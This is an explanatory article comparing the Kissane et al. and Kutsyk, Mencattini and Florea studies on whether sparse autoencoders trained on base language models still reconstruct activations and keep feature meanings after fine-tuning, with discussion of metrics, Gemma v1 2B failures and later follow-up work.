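# Do sparse autoencoders still work after fine-tuning? The Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea study compared with Kissane et al.

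## The two studies and how they test transfer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to read its internal state. At any point in the computation, that state is a long vector of numbers, called activations, with no evident meaning. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and researchers hope that many of them stand for things a person can recognise, such as Python code or a mention of the sea.

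An SAE learns from the activations of one model, but most models exist in several versions. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further on instructions and conversations to get a chat model. Other people fine-tune either version for purposes such as mathematics or programming. Each round of training changes the weights and therefore the activations. In 2024, two groups of researchers posted studies on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, testing whether an SAE trained on the base model transfers, meaning that it still works on the fine-tuned model without retraining. "Works" can mean that the SAE still reconstructs the activations accurately or that its individual features still do the same job, and an SAE could do one without the other.

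The practical reason to ask whether SAEs transfer is that training them takes a lot of computation. The first post's SAE for a single layer of one mid-sized model was trained on 800 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, count SAEs among the computationally demanding parts of interpretability work and move them between models of different sizes to save computation. *DLM-Scope* (2026) also tests transfer to avoid training an SAE for every instruction-tuned model, but it studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked text.

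The second post adds a safety argument. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a leading model, so interpreting the base models might be manageable, but fine-tuning is cheap and there are very many variants. Earlier work had shown that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. Taras Kutsyk, Tommaso Mencattini and Ciprian Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, asked whether interpretability is equally fragile. A safety analysis that relies on the base model's SAE features is of little use for a variant in which those features have lost their meaning.

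### Who wrote the posts

Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published the first post, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, on 18 July 2024. They presented it as an interim report with preliminary results. They wanted to save money and to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations, an effect that was poorly understood.

The second post is dated September 2024 in the reference list of *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). It was a project for BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals course and aimed to extend the results of Kissane and colleagues. Mencattini later announced on his web page that he and his co-authors had presented a paper version at UniReps, a workshop on neural representations at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference. Kutsyk's forum profile describes him as a winter 2024 scholar in MATS,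 a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, in the cohort of Nanda and Conmy. Both co-wrote the first post, though Kutsyk's connection with them may have begun after the course project.

### What the SAE does to an activation

Both studies attach their SAEs to the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer language model keeps for each token of text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Halfway through the model, the vector holds what the earlier layers have computed about the token and its context. It has 2,048 entries in Google's Gemma v1 2B and 4,096 in Mistral-7B.

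A model seems to represent far more properties of its input than this vector has entries. It can do so because only a few properties matter for any one token, so their directions can overlap without much confusion. This idea, called superposition, is why an SAE's dictionary is several times larger than the vector it describes.

Call the residual-stream vector x. The encoder computes an activation for each feature i:

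fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector and cᵢ a learned offset. If x points far enough along wᵢ, the feature switches on with a positive value; otherwise it stays at zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, the thing it contributes to the sum, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise

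‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations in proportion to their size, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, so a feature stays off unless it improves reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Without the second term, a dictionary with more features than x has dimensions could reconstruct x in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the loss would favor one that a human could interpret.

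The equations also show how transfer can fail. The values of wᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b are fitted to the base model's activations and stay fixed after training. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same small vector to every activation. Then wᵢ · x shifts by a constant for each feature, some features fire when they shouldn't, others fail to fire when they should, and the decoder adds up the wrong directions. Fine-tuning that rotates or stretches the activations does similar damage, and so would a new property for which the dictionary has no direction.

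### The splicing test and its measures

To measure how much a reconstruction has lost, researchers run the model on some text up to the chosen layer, replace the activations there with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and run the remaining layers. Then they compare the model's cross-entropy loss on next-token prediction with and without the replacement. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

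Loss delta is a model's loss with the SAE (the spliced loss) minus its loss without the SAE (the clean loss). Comparing spliced losses directly across two models would mislead, because their clean losses can already differ. On ordinary text, for example, Kissane and colleagues measured a clean loss of 1.51 for base Mistral-7B and 1.70 for its chat version.

Kissane and colleagues also quote loss recovered, which puts the spliced loss on a scale between two extremes. At the top is the clean model. At the bottom is a model whose activations at that layer have all become zero, a procedure called zero ablation:

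loss recovered = (zero-ablation loss − spliced loss) / (zero-ablation loss − clean loss)

For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the clean loss is 1.70 and the zero-ablation loss is 10.37. A hypothetical SAE that raised the loss to 2.00 would recover (10.37 − 2.00) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 8.37 / 8.67, or about 96.5%. A loss of 1.70 is equivalent to choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.00 to choosing among 7.4, so the model would be about a third less certain of the next token despite the nearly perfect score. Even a spliced loss of 2.57, which more than doubles the effective number of choices, would still score 90%.

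Almost any reconstruction beats the baseline used to calculate loss recovered, which replaces the activations with zeros. Mistral-7B's layers add no constants, so a vector of zeros stays zero all the way to the output, and the model gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that produces a loss of 10.37, the natural logarithm of 32,000. Kissane and colleagues concede that this baseline is very unrealistic, and point to Leo Gao's suggestion to express the damage as the reduction in training compute that would give an intact model the same loss. Kutsyk and colleagues report loss delta instead of loss recovered. Kissane and colleagues report loss delta too, so it is the better measure for comparing the two studies.

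Loss is blind to errors that the later layers happen to ignore. Both studies therefore also measure the reconstruction itself, by variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²)

The sums run over all tokens in the sample, and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, one that always returns the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. A few activations with very large norms can badly distort this measure, so both groups filter out these outliers, which make up less than 1% of activations.

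The last measure is L0, the average number of features active on a token. An SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately by using more features, so a good reconstruction is weaker evidence of transfer if L0 has risen sharply. Kutsyk and colleagues use the rule of thumb that L0 should stay below 1% of the dictionary size, which is about 160 features for their smaller dictionary and 655 for the larger. A sharp rise in L0 on a fine-tuned model may also mean that features are firing on activations they weren't trained to represent.

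### Two designs side by side

| | Kissane and colleagues | Kutsyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model pairs | Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, each with its chat version | Mistral-7B and MetaMath-Mistral-7B; Gemma v1 2B and a Python-code model |
| Fine-tuning | Instructions and conversation | Mathematics for Mistral; instructions, then Python code, for Gemma |
| Residual-stream layer | Mistral 16, Qwen 13, Gemma 9 | Mistral 8, Gemma 6 |
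| Dictionary width | Mistral 131,027 (as printed), Qwen 32,768, Gemma 32,768 | Mistral 65,536, Gemma 16,384 |
| Who trained the SAEs | Kissane (Mistral, Qwen) and Krzyzanowski (Gemma), one SAE per model | Josh Engels (Mistral) and Joseph Bloom (Gemma), base models only |
| Evaluation text | The Pile, a large general corpus; also about 50 instructions with the chat model's answers | The text on which each SAE was originally trained |
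| Sample size | 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile | 256K tokens for nearly all experiments |

The printed width of 131,027 is presumably a slip for 131,072, which is 32 times the 4,096 entries of Mistral's residual stream.

The studies differ most in the number of SAEs. Kissane and colleagues trained one on the base model and another on the chat model of each pair, at the same layer and with the same recipe, so they could test each SAE on both models. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea had a course deadline and decided not to train any. They took ready-made base SAEs from SAELens, a public software library, and ran each on the base model and the fine-tuned one, with the base-model result as their only baseline.

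A drop in quality does not by itself show that an SAE transferred badly. Suppose a base SAE explains 70% of the variance on the base model and 60% on the fine-tuned one. The SAE may fit the new activations badly, or fine-tuning may have made the activations harder to compress, so that no SAE of that size would do better. Training an SAE on the fine-tuned model would distinguish these explanations. If it also explained only 60%, the drop would not be evidence of poor transfer. Of the two studies, only Kissane et al. can make this comparison.

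One advantage of using a single dictionary is that feature 500 on the base model is also feature 500 on the fine-tuned model, so the second study can test features one by one without matching them first. But when a feature stops activating, this method doesn't show whether it has vanished or only changed direction, as Kutsyk acknowledged in the comments below the post.

The studies also differ in the depth of the layers they test. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so layer 16 is the midpoint and layer 8 is a quarter of the way in. Fine-tuning could change every layer, and changes in one layer feed into the next, so an early layer has had less opportunity to drift. Good transfer at layer 8 is therefore a weaker result than good transfer at layer 16. Because the studies use different layers and dictionary widths, it is fairer to compare the models within each study first and then compare the two patterns.

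The second study also did not test its specialised models on the subjects they were fine-tuned for. It tested the mathematics model on general text and did not try the Python model on a set of programs. Kutsyk and colleagues list this among their limitations. It leaves open whether the SAEs would still work on the text where fine-tuning presumably changed the models most. Kissane and colleagues did run a small check of this kind with their instruction data.

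The Gemma pair is the hardest to interpret because Dishank Shah fine-tuned its Python-code model from the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, not from the base model. The study therefore tests the base SAE on a model two rounds of fine-tuning away, compared with one round in the Mistral pair. Kissane and colleagues had already found that SAEs do not transfer between the base and chat versions of this model, so a failure on the Python-code model is little evidence about the effect of training on code. Separating the effects of the two rounds would require testing an SAE trained on the chat version on the Python-code model. Krzyzanowski had trained such an SAE, but his group released SAEs only for Mistral and Qwen.

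"Gemma-2b" in the second post means the 2-billion-parameter model of the first Gemma generation, here called Gemma v1 2B. It is easy to confuse with Gemma 2 2B, a second-generation model. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues confirm in *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?* that Bloom's SAEs are for Gemma v1 2B.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a test on Gemma 2 2B with an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 models. Splicing in the SAE raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and by 0.886 on the chat model, over 409K tokens of web text. Both increases are large, so the SAE describes both models rather poorly, but it is hardly any worse on the chat model. The problem with the first Gemma 2B therefore does not affect the whole Gemma family.

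## Reconstruction after fine-tuning: results and explanations

In both studies, the base SAE still reconstructed activations well on fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B but failed on fine-tuned versions of Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues also found that reconstruction held up for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Neither study establishes why Gemma v1 2B is different, and how good the reconstruction looks in the successful cases depends on the measure used.

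### Mistral and Qwen

Kissane and colleagues ran Mistral's chat model on the Pile with the base SAE spliced into layer 16, then again with the chat SAE. The model's loss was nearly identical with either SAE, although the base SAE had a higher L0. Both SAEs reconstructed less accurately on the chat model's answers to about 50 instructions than on the Pile, but the base SAE's results were again close to the chat SAE's, especially on loss.

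They report similar results for Qwen. In the table below, each version of Qwen and Gemma v1 2B runs once with its own SAE and once with the SAE from the other version of the same model.

| Model | SAE | L0 | Clean loss | Loss delta | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat | chat | 27 | 2.99 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Qwen chat | base | 18 | 2.99 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Qwen base | base | 22 | 2.29 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
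| Qwen base | chat | 44 | 2.29 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | chat | 60 | 3.13 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | base | 219 | 3.13 | 6.99 | −14.99 |
| Gemma v1 2B base | base | 39 | 2.11 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Gemma v1 2B base | chat | 6,928 | 2.11 | 96.19 | −2,662 |

Measured by loss, the base SAE works better on Qwen's chat model than the SAE trained for that model, and with fewer active features, but it explains clearly less of the variance (0.59 against 0.76). One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that the base SAE has no features for some of what chat training added, so its reconstruction pushes the chat model part of the way back towards the base model. The base model predicts the Pile better, with a clean loss of 2.29 against 2.99, so an error in that direction would offset some of the loss it adds. If this is right, loss on general text makes a base SAE look better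 than it is.

Kutsyk and colleagues got a comparable result for mathematics. Their table, shortened here, gives the base SAE's performance on the base and fine-tuned model of each pair:

| Model | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss delta | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83.37 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 90.22 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
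| Gemma v1 2B | 53.59 | 2.65 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python code | 84.74 | 3.29 | 7.50 | 4.21 | −10.27 |

The SAE increases loss on the mathematics model by almost exactly as much as on the base model, and it uses about 8% more features per token. The post's text describes variance explained as rising "a bit", but the table shows it falling from 0.68 to 0.58, which fits the authors' remark that reconstruction got slightly worse. Unexplained variance therefore grew by nearly a third, from 0.32 to 0.42, a noticeable loss of accuracy that hardly shows up in the loss delta.

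The similarity isn't trivial, because the MetaMath developers froze no layers. If they had trained only the layers after the SAE, the activations at layer 8 would have stayed the same and any SAE would have transferred perfectly.

### The failure on Gemma v1 2B

A variance explained of −10.27 means the squared error is 11.27 times the variance, since 1 − 11.27 = −10.27. On the Python-code model, the SAE does far worse than always predicting the mean activation. The loss of 7.50 is equivalent to choosing among about 1,800 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the intact model.

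L0 would not have revealed the problem, because it can be low even when the reconstruction is useless. It rose from 54 to 85, but 85 is only about 0.5% of the 16,384 features, well under the 1% rule of thumb. The base SAE that Kissane and colleagues ran on the Gemma chat model is also under 1%, with an L0 of 219 out of 32,768 features.

The 0.97 variance explained on the base model also overstates how well the Gemma SAE works. The Gemma SAE explains far more variance than the Mistral SAE, yet it increases loss more than three times as much (0.51 against 0.15). A few directions with very large variance may dominate the Gemma score, in which case an SAE could score well by reproducing those and still lose details that later layers need. Variance explained is more useful for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version than for comparing Gemma with Mistral.

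As a control, Kissane and colleagues tested the chat SAE on the Gemma chat model, where it explains 79% of the variance and raises the loss by only 0.06. The base SAE therefore fails on the chat model because its dictionary no longer fits the activations, not because they are unusually hard to compress. Transfer in the opposite direction is even worse. When the chat SAE runs on the base model, a fifth of its features fire on the average token and the loss reaches 98.30. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.45, so the base model with the chat SAE is putting almost all its probability on wrong tokens.

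The loss delta is lower on the Python-code model (4.21) than on the chat model (6.99). Kutsyk and colleagues had expected the extra round of training to make the metrics worse, and were not surprised that their SAE failed on the Python-code model, because it descends from the chat model. The two experiments used different SAEs, texts and layers (6 and 9), so comparing them can't establish whether code training helped or hurt.

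The second post adds one clean reconstruction result beyond chat tuning, for the mathematics model at one early layer and on general text. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite the post as showing that transfer to a chat-tuned model depends on the language model. They fairly describe the dependence on the model, but neither of the fine-tuned models in the post is simply a chat model. Both also kept their base model's vocabulary apart from a single padding token, so the result may not extend to fine-tuning that adds many new tokens, for example to support a new language.

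### How much the outlier filter hides

Both groups computed variance explained and spliced loss after removing outlier activations. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct these outliers very badly on the model they weren't trained on, and that the errors spread through the rest of the text. All the outliers in Gemma v1 2B fell on the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker at the start of each text. In Mistral's chat model, 53% fell on that token and 46% on newlines.

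A likely reason for the failure is that the beginning-of-sequence token has no earlier context, so its activation is the same vector every time within one model. An SAE can memorise that vector during training. Fine-tuning then changes the vector slightly, and because the vector is so long, a small relative error is large in absolute terms. Every later token can attend to the first one, which would explain the cascade.

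The norm thresholds in the two posts are probably on different scales, though the numbers are almost the same. Kissane and colleagues removed activations with a norm above 200 for Mistral and 300 for Gemma. Kutsyk and colleagues chose 200 and 290, and noted the similarity. But before applying their thresholds, Kissane and colleagues rescaled the activations so that their average norm was the square root of the number of entries, which is 64 for Mistral and about 45 for Gemma. Their threshold is therefore about three times the average norm for Mistral and 6.6 times for Gemma.

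Kutsyk and colleagues mention no such rescaling, and one of their measurements is evidence against it. They report an average distance of about 120 between the Gemma base model's activations and the Python-code model's. Two sets of vectors with an average norm of 45 can't be more than 90 apart on average, even if they point in opposite directions. If the raw norms in the two models are similar, a distance of 120 implies a typical norm of roughly 150, so a threshold of 290 is only about twice that.

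The studies also removed different shares of activations. Kissane and colleagues removed 0.19% from both Gemma models, 0.19% from base Mistral and 0.22% from its chat version. Kutsyk and colleagues removed 0.24% for Gemma and 0.7% for Mistral. They point out that all of these shares are below 1%, but this is only loose agreement, because any threshold chosen to isolate rare outliers will remove a small share.

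None of this fixes the Gemma SAEs, which fail even with the outliers removed. In both posts, an SAE that "transfers" works on more than 99% of tokens, but researchers must leave the remaining activations unchanged or repair the SAE first.

### Why Gemma?

Tom Lieberum, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared the weights of the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B and found that they differed unusually much compared with other fine-tuned models. Kissane and colleagues present this as the explanation, which is plausible because larger changes to the weights tend to move the activations further from what the SAE learned. But the evidence comes from one model, and Lieberum's comparison doesn't show which change made the SAE fail. A better test would be to fine-tune one base model for increasing lengths of time and test the SAE at each stage, which Kutsyk and colleagues suggest as future work.

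Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea's own predictor is the similarity between the two models' activations. They ran the same text through both models of a pair and took the cosine between the two activations at each token. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The mean was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. For vectors of equal length, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − cosine) times their squared length. That comes to 7% of the squared length for Mistral and 66% for Gemma, so Gemma's fine-tuned activations are much further from the base activations the SAE was trained on.

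This check takes little compute because it needs no SAE, and one could use it to screen fine-tuned models before trying anything else. But the evidence for it comes from only two model pairs, which also differ in model family, size, kind of fine-tuning and number of training rounds. Any of these differences would predict the outcome equally well. Kutsyk and colleagues call the relationship an unproven heuristic.

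A high cosine may also be a weak guarantee. A model's activations may all share a large component that carries no information about the particular token, so two activations can have a high cosine even when the informative part has changed a lot. For example, the cosine at the first token is close to 1 in both of the pairs that Kutsyk and colleagues studied, yet Kissane and colleagues saw their SAEs fail most consistently on this beginning-of-sequence token.

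Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar gap on a newer model. He fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and passed the activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same fixed SAE. After 2,000 examples of grade-school mathematics, the raw activations at layer 22 of 26 still had a cosine of 0.968, about the same as for the MetaMath pair, but the cosine between the SAE's feature activations was 0.708. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557. Chopra measured how much the features changed, not reconstruction error, and successful training should change them somewhat. Still, his results show that SAE features can change substantially even when the raw cosine is about 0.96.

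A former Google employee offered another explanation in the comments on the Kutsyk post. The commenter guessed that Google had made the two versions of Gemma 2B by distillation, training each separately to imitate a larger model, and that the two larger models were similar but different. The cosine of 0.67 would then mean that the two versions had started from related weights or at least shared their token embeddings, because unrelated models would have a cosine near 0. Kutsyk replied that he would expect the same gap between the base and chat models, since the later Python training had probably taken few update steps. That is also where Kissane and colleagues had found the break. His reply is compatible with separate distillation of the base and chat models, but the guess remains unconfirmed.

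### Loss, variance and depth in later studies

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al. (August 2024) repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B. They trained chat SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in the chat format, had the chat model write 1,024 responses, and spliced each kind of SAE into the model as it processed those responses. The base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did, but were further behind in variance explained.

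The same split appears in Qwen and in the MetaMath pair, where transfer looks nearly perfect when measured by loss but moderately worse when measured by variance explained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. A base SAE would miss the new features, which would lower variance explained but barely increase loss. They did not test this directly.

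Their setup deals with one worry about the Qwen numbers. The chat model wrote the responses, so the base model has no obvious advantage in predicting them, and a reconstruction that pushed the chat model back towards the base model should not lower the loss. Near-equal losses on this text are therefore better evidence of transfer than near-equal losses on the Pile. But on the users' prompts, splicing in a base SAE sometimes reduced the chat model's loss. Lieberum and colleagues explain this by noting that chat training does not train a model to predict what users write. This is a good reason to distrust small loss deltas on text that fine-tuning did not train the model to predict.

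They also tried rescaling the chat model's activations to the average norm of the base model's. This lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy very slightly worse, so a simple difference in scale doesn't explain the remaining gap in Gemma 2 9B. Nobody in these studies tried the same correction on Gemma v1 2B, where the gap is very large.

Most of this evidence comes from middle layers. *DLM-Scope* tests six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, using base and instruction-tuned SAEs trained with identical settings. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs behave almost identically in the instruction-tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base SAE raises the loss more than the instruction-tuned SAE does, and the difference is large on the model's own responses. The paper's "explained variance" divides the error by the mean squared length of the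 activations instead of their variance. This gives a higher score whenever the average activation isn't zero, so the values are not comparable with those in the two posts. The loss results are unaffected.

Chopra also found larger changes in deeper layers. On the mathematics task, feature similarity was 0.894 at layer 7 and 0.708 at layer 22. Both results suggest that layer 8, used in the MetaMath experiment, was a favourable choice for transfer. They are not enough to predict transfer in the layers near the end of Mistral, which neither of the 2024 posts covered.

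Researchers have reused base SAEs on much larger models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million features that researchers trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and then applied to chat conversations in post-trained versions. The evidence for transfer is strongest in the middle of the network.

### Repairing an SAE cheaply

When a base SAE transfers imperfectly, one can continue training it on the fine-tuned model. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral, training the base SAE on the chat model's activations over 5 million tokens of the Pile. Training a chat SAE from scratch took 800 million tokens, 160 times as many. The number of update steps fell only about tenfold, from about 195,000 to 20,000, because they also cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256.

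The repaired SAE matched the chat SAE on loss and variance explained and had a notably lower L0. This time Kissane and colleagues included the outliers in the evaluation, so the extra training had fixed the main defect of the original SAE. This was their first attempt on Mistral and they had not tuned the settings, so they suspected that the procedure could be improved.

Kutsyk and colleagues cite this result as evidence that SAEs which do not transfer by default can recover with little further training. The experiment does not show that much, because the Mistral SAE already worked on almost every token and the repair only dealt with the outliers. Kissane and colleagues did not report a repair of the Gemma SAE, whose reconstructions are worse than a constant. Five million tokens might be enough to repair it, or the dictionary might need so much relearning that starting from the base SAE saves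 little training.

Other work supports using an existing SAE as a starting point. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, the conference version of the paper by Chen, Merullo and colleagues, reports that starting from a smaller model's SAE can halve the compute needed to train one on a larger model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark instead adjusted the language model to suit a fixed SAE. With 15 million tokens of training, they closed 30% to 55% of the gap between spliced and clean loss on Gemma 2 models. This remedy is awkward for someone who wants to know what fine-tuning did to a model, because it alters the model again.

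At least one large project has since made it standard to start from the base SAE. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They initialised every chat SAE from the matching base SAE and fine-tuned it on the chat models' responses to real users' prompts. They report that this speeds up training and makes the two SAEs directly comparable. Google's researchers therefore chose to adapt the base SAEs to chat models before releasing them, even though base SAEs had transferred well on Gemma 2.

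McDougall and colleagues justify the method by citing Kissane and colleagues for the claim that it preserves both reconstruction quality and the interpretability of the features. The 2024 post supports the claim about reconstruction quality. However, Kissane and colleagues listed as a limitation that they had not evaluated whether the repaired SAE's features were as interpretable as those of a chat SAE trained from scratch, and warned that the repaired SAE would be less useful if its features were less interpretable.

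## Whether individual features keep their role

An SAE reconstructs an activation as a sum of features, and reconstruction error only measures how close the total is to the original. Suppose a feature fires on Python code in the base model. After fine-tuning, the model might use the same direction for any formatted block, including tables and lists. The SAE would still reconstruct those activations accurately, but the label "Python code" would be wrong. Neither loss delta nor variance explained would detect the change.

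SAEs trained from scratch can have similar reconstruction quality but few closely matching features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens was only modestly behind the reference on loss recovered, but just 2% of its features closely matched a feature in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A transferred SAE keeps its feature directions fixed, but the inputs that activate each feature may change.

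Kissane and colleagues left the question of how many features stay the same after fine-tuning, and how many change, appear or disappear, to future work. Kutsyk and colleagues made a first attempt to answer it.

### The feature transfer test

They adapted a method that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had used to look for the same feature in two different models. It has four steps:

1. Run the same 256K tokens through the base model and the fine-tuned model, and record each feature's activation on each token.
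2. Sample up to 1,000 "regular" features, meaning those that fire on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 tokens.
3. For each sampled feature, correlate its activations in the base model with its activations in the fine-tuned model, token by token.
4. Multiply the feature's decoder direction by each model's output matrix, which converts a residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Correlate the two lists of scores.

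Step 3 tests whether the feature fires in the same places. Step 4 was meant to test whether it pushes the model towards the same output tokens.

| Model pair | Mean activation correlation | Mean output-effect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 0.958 | 0.9996 |
| Gemma v1 2B and its Python-code model | 0.39 | 0.952 |

Most of the Mistral features scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on activation correlation. In Gemma, about 10% scored above 0.8, even though the SAE's reconstructions there are worse than predicting a constant. Kutsyk and colleagues suggested that any of these features that were interpretable in the base model would probably stay interpretable. But they didn't have time to read the text that activates the features, and they warned that the result could be noise.

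There are two technical reasons to take that warning seriously. First, a feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens fires only two or three times in the whole sample, so one shared strong activation could give it a high correlation. Second, Kutsyk and colleagues removed outlier activations when they measured reconstruction, but not in this test. A feature that fires on the beginning-of-sequence token would therefore have a few huge values in matching positions, and these would dominate the correlation. Repeating the test without beginning-of-sequence tokens would show how much of the 10% depends on them.

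Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If fine-tuning doubled every activation of a feature, the score would still be 1, even though the feature would have twice the influence on later layers.

The Mistral average could also hide large changes in a few features, possibly the ones a safety researcher wants to find. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of SAE features at layer 25. If MetaMath's training had completely changed 100 of the Mistral SAE's 65,536 features, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two of them, and the mean would hardly change.

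It is also hard to guess from the training task which features will change. Chopra pushed the original activations of Gemma 3 1B along the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them, and noted which features switched on or off most often. For grade-school mathematics, the largest group of these features at layer 22 concerned code, although the task contained no code. This is at most a hint, because that group had only 5 of 20 features and a language model had sorted them using automatically generated descriptions.

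### The authors' correction

Kutsyk and colleagues first read the output-effect scores as evidence that the surviving Gemma features also had similar downstream effects, but they soon added a correction to the post. Step 4 uses the same decoder direction for both models because there is only one SAE. Only the output matrix differs, so the score mostly measures how much fine-tuning changed that matrix, and a feature that never fired in the fine-tuned model could still score 0.95.

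They also compared the overall size of the two Gemma output matrices and found a ratio of 1.117. This is weak evidence of similarity by itself, since unrelated matrices can have the same size. The 0.952 is better evidence, but neither number shows whether the fine-tuned model still represents the feature along the old direction. The activation correlation doesn't show this either, because it depends on the encoder vector and not on the decoder direction.

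Even with two separately learned directions, step 4 would miss most of what a feature does. It covers only the direct path from the feature to the output, and most of Mistral's layers come after layer 8 and can use the feature in other ways. The post's evidence for feature transfer therefore consists of the activation correlations.

### Dead features

Kutsyk and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never fires in the 256K-token sample. In base Gemma, 48.1% of features were dead, or about 7,900 of 16,384. In the Python-code model, 0.1% were, or about 16. In the Mistral pair, the share fell from 0.76% to 0.64%, a difference of about 80 features.

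The Gemma figures, though large, don't show that features lost their meaning, because a dead feature has none. It is a by-product of SAE training, and no activation triggers its encoder vector. When thousands of these features start firing, the activations have moved into regions that the SAE's training data didn't cover.

The revived features fire weakly, with a highest activation of 1.1 in a sample of 100. Kutsyk and colleagues conclude that a little more SAE training could easily correct them, though they did not try it.

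Their other evidence for weak firing is less direct. A correlation is undefined when a feature is always zero in one model, so they replaced zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, took the base-10 logarithm of each activation, and averaged the absolute difference between the models. This "activation error" mostly reflects how often a feature fires. A token where the activation goes from 0 to 1 adds 10 before averaging, and a change from 0 to 0.01 still adds 8.

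The mean error for the revived Gemma features was 0.025, which implies that they fire on roughly 0.25% of tokens. At that rate, 7,900 of them would add about 20 active features to the average token, or about two thirds of the rise in L0 from 54 to 85. For Mistral, the error was 0.0003, which mainly shows that the revived features fire very rarely, though Kutsyk and colleagues took it to mean that they fire very weakly.

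Only two of Gemma's features went from active to dead, with errors of 0.34 and 3.19. By the same calculation, the second fired on about a third of all tokens in the base model and never in the fine-tuned one, which is a bigger change than in any feature that went from dead to active.

### What a single SAE cannot distinguish

A reader of the post suggested counting the features that go dead after fine-tuning to measure what the model can no longer detect. Kutsyk replied that their setup could not measure this, because a feature can go dead either because the fine-tuned model no longer represents the corresponding property or because it represents it along a different direction.

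High correlations don't have this problem. If a feature fires on the same tokens with the same relative strength, the fine-tuned model still carries that information where the SAE can detect it. Mistral's 0.958 is therefore good evidence that most features survived. Gemma's 0.39 is harder to interpret, because its features may have moved rather than vanished.

As a solution, Kutsyk proposed training a second SAE on the fine-tuned model and matching features across the two SAEs by when they fire. A feature that had only changed direction would then have a partner with a similar activation pattern. A feature of the fine-tuned model with no partner in the base SAE could be called new only if the base SAE had found every feature of the base model, which Kutsyk called "a pretty strong assumption". Otherwise, the base model might already have had the feature. Concluding that a base feature has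 vanished requires the same assumption about the second SAE.

Later work suggests that the assumption is false for ordinary SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others, and many of these unshared features were interpretable.

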